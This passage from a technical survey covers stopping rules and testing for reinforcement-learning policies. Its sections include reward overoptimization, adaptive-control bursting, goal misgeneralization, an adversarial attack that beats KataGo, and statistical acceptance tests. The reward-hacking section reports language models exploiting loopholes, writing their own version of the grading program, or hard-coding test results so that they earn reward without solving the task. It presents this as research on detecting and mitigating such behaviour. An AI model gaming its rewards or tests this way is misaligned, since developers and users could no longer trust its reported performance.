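where K is the divergence that the developer allows. Beyond K ≈ ln M, further training risks overoptimization without raising the achievable gain. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises ln M only from 6.4 to 12.6. Having 500 times as much data therefore justifies about twice the divergence, and it raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

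Aouad and colleagues found that the predicted dependence on M fitted their experiments well, but they chose among answers that a fixed model had already written instead of training a policy. The right limit also depends on how much the comparisons for one question reveal about other questions, which is hard to know beforehand.

### A rule based on how wrong the reward could be

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably prevents the true reward from falling if the developer knows how wrong the proxy reward could be.

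They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies form a point in a high-dimensional space. The expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. The angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions differ. At 0 degrees they give the same ranking of all policies, and at 180 degrees they give the opposite ranking.

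At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true reward rises too. But the frequencies have limits, since a policy can't take one action more than 100% of the time. Once the policy reaches a limit, training has to turn and follow the boundary, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a delivery robot earns rewards for speed, but its owner also wants to avoid spills. Learning to drive instead of standing still increases the reward and helps the owner. Once the robot drives at top speed on every straight, it can save more time only by taking corners faster, which spills the cargo.

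Let φ be the angle between the direction of training and the proxy's direction. If the true reward could be up to θ degrees from the proxy, it could start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once cos φ is less than sin θ. The developer can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it determines how fast the proxy rises. The rule is to keep the current policy as soon as the next update would give

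(gain in proxy return) / (change in the frequencies) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its steepest possible rate, and if θ is 10 degrees, at less than 17% of that rate. A plateau rule roughly amounts to waiting until the rate is almost zero, which is safe by this standard only if the proxy is almost perfect.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as grid mazes, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, but never fell when they used the rule with the correct angle.

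However, the rule lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise. In four-fifths of cases the true reward would not have fallen, so stopping early could only reduce the reward achieved.

The guarantee fails if the developer underestimates the angle. In the worst case, the true reward can then fall as far as it would without the rule. For large systems, the developer also has to estimate the frequencies from recorded episodes, which can take a lot of resources and be imprecise.

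### When reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. In recent experiments with language models, it began at very different points in training, and in some cases it never began.

Reward hacking can begin almost immediately. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems that contained a loophole. The proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 updates. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the problems and reached zero after two. A developer who saw only the proxy might have taken its fast rise to a high, stable plateau for a success.

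As a remedy, Deng, Huang and colleagues restrict the updates to directions the model followed during a short period of clean training. One version still had a true reward of 0.529 after two passes. Stopping the ordinary run exactly at its peak would have achieved almost as much, but finding that peak requires a measure of the true reward. They describe their results as preliminary.

Models can behave differently on the same task. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), most models learned to exploit the proxy within 100 updates, after earlier training on examples that included some hacks. Two of them hacked in 80% to 90% of their answers at the peak. Some models started hacking once their true reward had levelled off, so a plateau rule based on the true reward would have worked for them. Others switched from correct solutions to hacks. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked.

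Even runs with identical settings can differ. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own version of the program that tested its answer. In the others, it could hard-code the results of the example tests it had seen. Deng et al. define the onset of reward hacking as the first update at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

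The onset varied between repeated runs and with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. More answers per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to discover a rare hack. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach the onset sooner. A number of updates that was safe in one run may therefore be too many in another.

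SimHack is a simple simulation of how hacking spreads during training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the onset of hacking, when half the answers are hacks, for a larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs with the target settings. The researchers then used SimHack to choose problem orders that delayed the onset by 97% on average. SimHack could help a developer set a training budget, but the budget should end well before the predicted onset.

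More training doesn't always make reward hacking worse. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) doubled the length of training on an easier set of programming problems from 400 to 800 updates, and the hacking rate barely changed. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts. Its reward and the scores from an independent judge, another language model, rose together for up to 2,000 updates, apart from a slip in the judge's score from 3.6 to 3.5 after update 1,500. The paper attributes this agreement to a reward based on discrete comparisons instead of a neural network's score.

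There is some direct evidence that early stopping helps. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) ended training when a detector found signs of reward hacking. Its policy did much better than one trained with the same reward model and no early stopping, and also beat one trained with a divergence penalty. However, GPT-4 judged the answers, so this evidence also relies on a proxy.

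Relying on a proxy can also end training too soon, as stopping on validation loss would have done in Cowling's robot-arm experiments. The training loss was even more misleading. Across training sets of different sizes, lower training loss went with less success on the robot, with correlations between loss and success of 0.51 to 0.86 for three kinds of policy. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly without learning the task.

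### Stopping without a full measure of the goal

These stopping rules all need information about the true goal that a developer usually lacks, since a developer who could easily measure the goal would train on it. Gao and colleagues had a gold model, Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle between the proxy and true rewards, and the SimHack experiments used reliable tests to identify hacks.

But a measurement that is impractical to use throughout training may still be practical for occasional checks. Suppose the true rewards in the mathematics experiment are success rates, and the developer tests the model on 100 trusted problems at each check. The fall from 50.5% to 19% is about five times the standard error of the difference, so the developer would almost certainly notice it. A fall of 5 percentage points would be smaller than the standard error and could easily go unnoticed. The developer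 must keep the trusted problems out of training.

A few trials on a real robot can correct a success rate estimated from many simulated trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which the developer runs the same trials on the robot and in the simulator to estimate the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times on the robot. The estimated bias is therefore 10 percentage points, which lowers the estimated success rate to 80%. The method reduces the number of robot trials by only 20% to 25% compared with an equally precise test without simulation. The developer should repeat the paired trials as training continues, because a later policy may exploit the simulator in a new way.

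Another approach is to train several reward models and stop when they begin to disagree, or when the lowest of their scores begins to fall. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If each of five models has an independent 10% chance of overrating a particular trick, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. But if the people who compared the answers tended to prefer long ones, all five models may learn to overrate length, and their agreement would be little evidence that an answer is good. Aouad and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods that reduce overoptimization, but the title of a paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

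A developer can also choose between policies that have converged in simulation by comparing their worst cases. For each policy, *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) calculates the lowest average performance that could result if real conditions differed from the simulated ones by a limited amount. In tests on walking robots and other tasks, this estimate predicted real performance more reliably than the simulator's own score.

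Someone still has to choose a number for such a bound, such as the angle θ or the allowed difference from the simulator. If the number is too small, the bound may not cover the real goal or the real machine, and if it is too large, the developer may give up a better policy unnecessarily. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements, so even a worst-case rule works better with some trusted measurements of the true goal.

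## Converged policies that fail in conditions training did not cover

A policy can still have a serious fault after its score has leveled off for good, even if the score measures the real goal. If the training data never cover part of the task, mistakes there don't lower the score, so the score gives the learner no signal to correct them. Control engineers encountered this problem decades ago in systems simple enough to analyze by hand.

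### Correct output from wrong parameters

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs a machine, which engineers call the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, retell an example that Anderson published in 1985. The plant follows

y_{k+1} = a y_k + b u_k

where y_k is the output at step k, u_k is the controller's input to the plant, and a and b are unknown. The controller has to hold the output at 1.

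Suppose the true values are a = 0.5 and b = 1. Holding the output at 1 then takes a constant input of 0.5, so once the output has settled, every observation gives the same equation:

1 = a + 0.5b

The true values, a = 0.5 and b = 1, satisfy a + 0.5b = 1, but so do a = 0 with b = 2, and a = 0.9 with b = 0.2. An input of 1 would distinguish these plants immediately, because the next output would be 1.5, 2 or 1.1 respectively. But the controller never sends that input, and from constant data it can learn only the value of a + 0.5b.

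More data of the same kind don't help. To learn both parameters, the controller needs signals that keep varying enough, a condition known as persistent excitation. Let φ_k be the list of signals at step k, here (y_k, u_k). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every window of that length and every direction v of length 1 in parameter space,

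Σ (v · φ_k)² ≥ α

In the example, φ_k is always (1, 0.5). If a rises by 1 while b falls by 2, the predicted output changes by 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The sum in that direction stays at zero however many steps training runs, so neither a longer budget nor more patience would reveal the error.

The wrong parameters matter because they determine how the controller reacts to a disturbance. The controller in the example uses the rule u_k = −θ₁y_k + θ₂, which gives

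y_{k+1} = (a − bθ₁) y_k + bθ₂

With the values above, any pair with θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5 keeps an undisturbed output at exactly 1. A deviation from 1, however, is multiplied by 0.5 − θ₁ at every step. Three such pairs respond very differently to a deviation of 0.1, if the parameters stay fixed:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Undisturbed output | Deviation multiplied each step by | Deviation ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
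| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.035 |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | 1 | −1.1 | 0.26 |

All three controllers would get a perfect score on an undisturbed plant. After a disturbance, the first removes the deviation in one step, the second takes 22 steps to shrink it to a tenth of its original size, and the third makes it grow.

Annaswamy and Fradkov stress one advantage of adaptive controllers, which is that they can keep a plant on target before they have learned its true parameters. Engineers can often prove that a controller will do this, but the proof for the basic method assumes no disturbances, and real plants always have some.

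### Bursts after a long calm

Disturbances make the estimates drift. In the example, they can move θ₁ and θ₂ along the line of equally good pairs, and nothing pulls the parameters back because the error stays small. When θ₁ gets close to 1.5, the multiplier approaches −1 and the output starts to swing from side to side. These swings are varied enough for the controller to correct its parameters, and the output settles. Then the drift can begin again. Engineers call these episodes bursts. A chart of the error would show a long flat stretch near zero, during which a plateau rule would have judged training complete, then a sudden spike and another flat stretch.

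Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an even smaller example, with only one parameter to learn. The controller's model of the plant leaves out a constant push, a. Its estimator attributes the push to the parameter θ instead, and settles at

estimate = θ₀ + a/y₀

where θ₀ is the true value and y₀ the target. In one of his simulations θ₀ is 1.5, a is 0.9 and y₀ is 1. The output settles at exactly 1 with an estimate of 2.4, which is 60% too high. That resting point is stable, but only just. According to Åström's linearised equations, it becomes unstable with these settings once a exceeds about 0.95. In simulations with an unstable resting point, he shows bursts.

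Random noise can produce bursts too. Åström considers a system in which noise disturbs both the output and, through the adaptation, the coefficient that pulls the output back to zero. If the two noises are independent, with strength s on the output and r on the coefficient, the variance of the output settles at s/(2 − r). With s = 0.5, this is 0.25 when r is 0 and 5 when r is 1.9. Above r = 2, the variance grows without limit. The mean stays at zero throughout, so checking only the average error would not reveal the problem.

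*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) suggests feeding the plant more varied input signals. The variation must be large enough compared with the disturbances, and it moves a plant that the controller is supposed to hold still. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a good controller has to combine probing, to learn about the plant, with caution, to keep it stable. Reinforcement learning has the same conflict between exploring and using what the policy already does well.

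Another remedy is to stop learning, as *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) proposes for controllers that damp vibrations in flexible structures. Its stopping rule tracks the typical size of the vibration, with more weight on recent values, and freezes the controller's parameters once this size falls below a chosen threshold.

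Freezing the parameters prevents the drift but keeps whatever error they had at that moment. If an engineer froze Åström's estimate at 2.4, the output would stay at 1 as long as the target did. If the target then changed to 2, the output would settle at about 1.53. Changing the target once before accepting the controller would expose this error.

*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists bursting among the failures that, in Anderson's view, justify some practitioners' distrust of adaptive control. Neural networks have not removed the problem. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) explains that a network's tracking error can reach zero while its weights are still wrong, and that the weights may then drift indefinitely. Annaswamy and Fradkov also warn that when a network has been trained extensively on one plant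 and the plant then changes unexpectedly, the system is highly prone to bursts. In 2021 they considered the analysis of such a system an open problem.

A policy with fixed parameters can't drift, but it can have the same kind of hidden error, because a bad policy may have performed as well as a good one on its training data.

### A game learned from one kind of opponent

In a game, the opponent determines much of what the learner experiences. In *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Jamieson and Upadhyay (2022) trained programs to play tic-tac-toe, nine men's morris and mancala, and distinguished two meanings of convergence. They call a program stable when its ratio of wins and draws to losses stays constant, give or take one, for at least 20 more trials. They say it has fully solved the game when it appears to play perfectly against a strong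 opponent, and they then continued training for another 5,000 games to rule out luck.

They warn that a learner with a weak teacher might become stable without solving the game. A learner that practised tic-tac-toe against random moves was still losing some games after 50,000. Better teachers were much faster. The minimax opponents in the study work out the best move by looking ahead through the possible replies, and one of them always makes the same choice between equally good moves:

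| Teacher | Tic-tac-toe | Nine men's morris | Mancala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, always the same choice | 200 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Learner that had already converged | 300 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Minimax, random choice between equal moves | 6,000 | 7,000 | 17,000 |
| Twin that learns at the same time | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |

The numbers are games played until the learner met the "fully solved" test. The learner in the first row needed only 200 games, but its teacher always replied in the same way, so it saw very little of the game. A tic-tac-toe game has at most nine moves, so 200 games can reach at most 1,800 different positions after the empty board, out of 5,478 legal ones, and many of those games would be repeats. A perfect player needs a good reply to every move an opponent could make, though it doesn't need to have seen every position.

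Even the learner trained against its twin did not play perfectly. In Jamieson and Upadhyay's tournament, it drew all its games against both minimax programs, as a perfect player would, but it lost 15 out of 100 games when a random player went first. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with correct play, so a program that has solved it never loses. Neither minimax program lost to the random player.

The learner most likely answered a random player's odd moves badly because it had trained against a competent twin that rarely made them. Its training curve would have shown only draws. A hundred games from each side of the board against a poor opponent were enough to find the fault. For a game this small, a developer could also check the learner's reply in every position it can reach.

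### The right score for the wrong goal

A policy can also learn to pursue something that only coincided with the goal during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the policy typically avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

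Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The policy's skills carry over to the new conditions but no longer serve the intended goal. Unlike the flawed proxies discussed earlier, the reward here was correct, since it came from reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned exactly the same reward in every training level. New levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin would have been in the same place.

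The researchers found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. A developer may still be unable to tell from the training curve whether a policy goes to the coin or always runs right. Suppose the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, and a policy that always runs right misses half of those coins. Its success rate is then 99%, compared with 100% for a policy that goes to the coin. If each check used 100 test episodes, the policy that always runs right would succeed in all of them in more than a third of checks. If the developer tested only levels with a moved coin, the success rates would be 50% and 100%.

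To design that test, the developer has to notice that the coin never moves. It helps to list what stayed constant throughout training, such as the starting position, the lighting or the direction of the goal, and change one item at a time.

### Equal scores, different policies

Runs that differ only in their seed can learn different behavior where the data don't determine what to learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use. The adaptive controller's line of equally good parameters is a simple case. A neural network has far more parameters, which give it far more ways to get the same score.

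Their experiments mostly concerned supervised learning. They trained image classifiers with settings that were identical except for the random seed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more in stress tests, such as tests on pixelated images. Networks that detected eye disease in photographs showed a similar pattern when tested on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

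This can happen to a controller too. On Cowling's robot arm, policies with almost identical validation errors differed greatly in how often the arm started moving.

Nearly identical training curves from such runs show only that the runs agree under the tested conditions, though a developer could easily take them as a sign of reliability. To find out whether the runs agree under other conditions, the developer can put policies trained from several seeds through the same stress test and look at the spread of scores. If five pole-balancing policies all score 500 with the usual pole but 490, 470, 350, 120 and 40 with a slightly heavier one, the training setup has left the response to a heavier pole largely to chance.

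The result of a stress test therefore applies only to the policy that was tested. If the developer later retrains with a new seed, perhaps to fix a minor fault, they have to repeat the test on the new policy, even if its ordinary score is identical to the old one's.

### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

KataGo is an open-source program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained a second program to beat it. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

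The attacker was a weak Go player that human amateurs could beat. Its main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Human players learned the trick and also beat KataGo with it.

A developer watching KataGo's training would have seen its strength rise against earlier versions of itself and then level off far above human play. None of those versions used this attack, so the weakness did not hurt KataGo's results during training. The best-response test described earlier revealed it. If players alternate colours, a perfect player scores at least half the points on average against any opponent. KataGo was among the best players in the world by the usual measures, but it won less than 3% of its games against this attacker, at least 47 percentage points below what a perfect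 player is guaranteed.

The obvious remedy is to train on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- training on positions that people had constructed to show the known attack;
- many rounds in which an attacker and the defending program took turns to train against each other;
- a different type of neural network.

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

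During such a defence, the program's score against known attackers can climb to nearly 100% and stay there. That score can mislead the developer, just as the tic-tac-toe learner's draws against its twin can. To test the defence, the developer has to train a new attacker after the defending program has stopped learning. Even if that attacker fails, a stronger one might succeed.

Testing against an attacker is too pessimistic for many controllers. A drone that fails only when gusts are timed to exploit its weaknesses may be good enough, because real wind isn't timed that way. Its developer mostly needs to know how it performs across the conditions it is likely to meet.

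### Testing on a range of environments

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way to measure evaluation overfitting, which it defines as doing well in an evaluation without doing well in the conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. Its extreme example is a benchmark with a known best solution, where a program that already contains that solution would outscore every program that has to learn the task.

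Fresh episodes don't protect against this failure if they all come from the same environment. Whiteson and colleagues therefore draw whole environments from a distribution. The developer tunes the learner on some of them, and an evaluator tests it on others. In one competition task, a program had to hover a simulated helicopter in wind whose speed changed from trial to trial and was not given to the program.

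Whiteson and colleagues demonstrated the method with a learner that adjusts to the range of its sensor values. They randomly altered three standard tasks, chose the best of 3,024 settings on 25 environments, and tested it on 100 new ones. The adjustable learner clearly beat a version with one fixed range for all environments, and roughly matched a version that was given the correct range each time. In a single environment, a developer could have found the right range by trial and error, so the ability to adjust would have seemed useless. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the distribution of environments to favour the adjustable learner.

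They were comparing learning methods, but a developer can test a finished policy in the same way by drawing new environments, for example by moving the coin, making the pole heavier or varying the opponent.

An average over environments can hide failures, just as an average over episodes can. Suppose strong gusts occur in 2% of the environments and the drone always crashes in them. Its average success rate could still be 98%, and a sample of 100 environments has a 13% chance of containing no strong gusts. Reporting results separately for each wind speed, with a minimum number of trials for each, avoids both problems.

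The method's main limit is that somebody has to choose the distribution of test environments. Suppose a developer tests a drone in winds of up to 10 metres per second, and it succeeds every time. If the wind at the delivery site is stronger than that on 12% of days and the drone can't fly on those days, the real success rate is 88%. Testing in another thousand environments from the same distribution would only make the developer more confident in the incorrect 100% figure.

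Whiteson and colleagues use the term "uncertainty overfitting" for tailoring a learner to a distribution that only approximates the real one. To guard against this, a neutral third party can keep the distribution secret and give the developer only a fixed set of sample environments. This suits a competition, but it is hard to maintain for years. The tester can instead draw the distribution itself at random, so that one round of tests has mostly calm weather and another mostly storms. This needs no secrecy, but it can take impractically many trials, and somebody still has to decide how calm and how stormy the rounds can be. For the drone, a few years of wind records from the delivery site would be a better basis for that decision than the training curve.

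## Testing the fixed policy before it is used

After choosing realistic test conditions, a drone's developer sets up an acceptance test by deciding in advance how many flights to run and how many crashes to tolerate. The developer then switches learning off, runs the policy on fresh flights and accepts it only if the number of crashes stays within the limit.

The fixed policy needs its own test because the training record describes a series of different policies. The developer has also already used that record to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep, so the chosen checkpoint's recorded score is too high on average. An acceptance test checks whether the policy meets its users' needs, which a plateau rule can't do because it only compares the policy with earlier ones.

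A test result applies only to the exact policy tested. In the experiments on simulated walking robots, a single update to a good policy sometimes made the robot fall over, so the developer needs to test again after any update. Each new test also gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. The developer needs new trials each time, because adjusting a policy until it passes a fixed set of trials amounts to training on them.

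### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. It is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule gave an upper bound on the keypad robot's chance of success after a series of failures.

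| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95% is the chance that the test rejects a policy that fails 1% of the time, not the chance that a policy that passes is safe. Suppose nine out of ten candidates are bad policies that fail 1% of the time, and the tenth is a good one that fails 0.1% of the time. Each bad policy has a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials, and the good one has a 74% chance. About 38% of the policies that pass are then bad, because most of the candidates were bad.

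The test also rejects the good policy 26% of the time, although that policy's failure rate is only a tenth of the limit. A developer can make this less likely by running 473 trials and allowing at most one failure, which keeps the bound at 1% and raises the good policy's chance of passing to 92%. But the developer has to choose this version before testing starts. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and only then extend the test to 473, a policy that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

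These figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a robot always behaves the same way from the same starting position, and the developer runs 30 trials from each of ten randomly chosen positions. The 300 trials contain only ten independent results, so if the robot never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, not 1%.

The trials also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the policy. Independent trials each count fully toward the bound on the failure rate, but that bound applies only to the conditions tested. For example, indoor flights can't establish a bound on a drone's failure rate in rain, however many are flown.

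### Bounding a robot's success rate

Many robot policies fail too often for developers to realistically require a test with no failures. Developers can instead calculate a lower bound on the policy's success rate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. During training, there were no other objects on the table.

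The robot did 50 trials with another red object in view and 50 with extra objects of other colours. It succeeded 4 times in the first setting and 38 times in the second. The 95% lower bounds on its success rate were 3.5% and 64.1%. If a user needs a success rate of 60%, only the second result is good enough. The second bound is 12 percentage points below the observed rate of 76% because there were only 50 trials.

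The usual lower bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would occur 5% of the time. Vincent and colleagues use a less common version that first adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the bound as tight as possible for its confidence level, but two testers with identical results can report different bounds. With 4 successes in 50 trials, the bound could fall between about 2.8% and 4.0%.

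They checked the method on five simulated tasks after changing the colours of objects or walls. For each task, they calculated 100 bounds on the success rate, each from 40 trials. The bounds held 90% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The effects of the colour changes were hard to predict. Turning a cube blue did little harm, but performance fell sharply when a can became lime green and the floor beige.

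A success rate treats a near miss and a disaster alike. If each trial produces a score, the developer can instead bound the share of trials that fall below every possible score. A standard formula adds the same margin to each observed share:

√( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

Here α is the acceptable chance of error. With 50 trials and α = 0.05, the margin is 17 percentage points. If 10% of the trials scored below 100, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is at most 27%. The same margin holds for every other cutoff score at once. Vincent and colleagues use an exact calculation that gives a somewhat smaller margin.

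They recommend writing down, before the first trial, how many trials will be run and how the starting conditions will be chosen. They also warn against running trials until enough of them succeed, and against letting the light change as the sun sets, because the trials then no longer measure a single success rate.

### Stopping a comparison early

Real trials take time, so a developer may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The confidence sequences discussed earlier allow this at the price of wider intervals. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, reduce that price for comparisons between two policies by setting a maximum number of trials. Their method, STEP, works as follows:

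1. The tester chooses the maximum number of trials per policy and the acceptable chance of declaring a policy better when it isn't, for example 50 trials and 5%.
2. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the trials. In the example, each trial adds 0.1%.
3. Before testing starts, a computer works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each trial without exceeding the risk allowed so far.
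4. The tester runs each policy once, looks up the two counts and either stops or continues.

If the counts never justify a decision, the test ends without one. This doesn't mean that the policies are equally good.

| Comparison | Success rates in all available trials | Available trials per policy | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints that fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
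| One policy cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Two models that put a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Two models that stack cubes in simulation | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The savings in trials are large when one policy is much better than the other, but the usual number of robot trials is far too small to tell closely matched policies apart. Snyder and colleagues estimate that they would need to allow up to 500 trials per policy to confirm the difference in the carrot task, if the observed rates were the true ones.

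In the towel task, raising the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500 increased the number run before a decision only from 19 to 23. A tester can therefore set a high maximum in case a comparison is hard, without making an easy one much longer.

Both towel-folding checkpoints came from the same training run, one after 10,000 updates and the other after 80,000. The validation error fell by only 16% between them, while the success rate rose by 36 percentage points, so here too the error was a poor guide to the success rate. However, the trials used five starting positions, ten times each, so the result applies most directly to those positions.

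STEP requires each trial to count as a success or a failure. It also can't show that the better policy is good enough to use. In the cube-stacking comparison, for example, the better policy succeeded in only 3% of trials.

### Looking for rare failures

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate is unacceptable. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, its cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident before the company could be 95% confident that the accident rate was below one per 100 million miles.

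Uesato and colleagues searched for failures instead of relying on random tests to find them. They used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a humanoid, also simulated, which failed if it fell. The median humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training on fewer than 300,000 episodes. A random test of 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of finding no failure, and a test of 300,000 would still have a 6.5% chance.

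It is hard to learn what causes failures that almost never occur. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using weaker policies from earlier in the same training run, which failed more often but in related ways:

1. During training, they recorded each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and whether the policy failed.
2. They trained a second network to predict failure from this record.
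3. To test the final policy, they drew many starting conditions at random and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. They repeated this with new starting conditions until the policy failed.

The predictor only needs to rank the starting conditions by how likely the final policy is to fail from them. The ranking is still correct if the predictor overestimates every risk by a factor of a hundred.

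| Median over five policies | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time by random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid. A simpler search repeated the starting conditions that had led to failures during training. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid policy, but found none in one of the five policies, because that policy had learned to handle those starting conditions.

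A search can show that failures exist, but the developer may also need to know how common they are. Suppose 1% of starting positions are hard, the robot falls from 1% of those, and it never falls from the others. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random trials have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure. If the developer starts half of the 1,000 trials from hard positions, they will see about five failures. Hard positions are 50 times as common in these trials as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. The five failures count as 0.1, and the estimated rate is 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

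Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to choose trials in a similar way, then corrected the estimated failure rate for that selection. Getting an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 750 episodes for the car, compared with 11,000 by random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000.

Predictor-guided testing also helped choose a checkpoint from 50 humanoid policies taken from different stages of training. In a random test longer than training itself, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36. The policy selected by the predictor-guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

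This approach depends on the final policy failing in ways similar to earlier versions. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may direct the search away from it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random trials alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of trials. Their search also varied only the starting conditions. The later attacks on Go programs searched more widely, because the attacker chose each of its moves.

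### Training until a proof succeeds

A developer can use the failures found by a search as new training examples. If the search covers every state in a region and finds no failure, training can end with a proof that the policy has no such failures in that region.

Control engineers often prove that a controller will bring a system to its target by finding a Lyapunov function. This function, V, gives every state a number, much like the height of a ball in a bowl. It has to meet three conditions:

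- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else in the region.
- V falls whenever the controlled system moves, except at the target.

If a function meets these conditions, a system that starts low enough in the bowl must end up at the target, so the function serves as a certificate for the controller. The starting height matters because a system that starts near the edge of the region might leave it, and the proof doesn't cover what happens outside.

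*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) describes how to learn the controller and the certificate together:

1. The learner proposes a controller and a function V, and adjusts both until they meet the conditions on a set of training states.
2. A second program, the falsifier, searches the region for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If the falsifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training states and tries again.
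4. If the falsifier proves that no such state exists, training stops.

A small invented example shows the difference from an ordinary stopping rule. Suppose a system moves at the rate x³ + u, where x is its distance from the target and u is the controller's input. The region runs from −2 to 2. The controller is u = −kx, the learner has to choose k, and V is x². V then changes at the rate

2x² × (x² − k)

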